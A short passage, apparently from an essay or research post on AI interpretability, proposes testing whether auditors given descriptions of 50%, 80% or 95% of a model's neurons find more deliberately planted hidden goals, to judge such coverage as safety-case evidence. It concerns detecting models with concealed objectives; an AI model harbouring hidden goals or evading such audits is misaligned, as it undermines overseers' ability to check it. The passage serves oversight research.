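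Developers could test whether explaining more of a model also makes it easier to check. They could give auditors descriptions of 50%, 80% and 95% of a model's neurons and count how many planted goals the auditors find at each level. If the success rate rose with coverage, the share of explained neurons could start to serve as evidence in a safety case. If it stayed flat, developers would know that the missing understanding lay elsewhere, perhaps in how the neurons work together.
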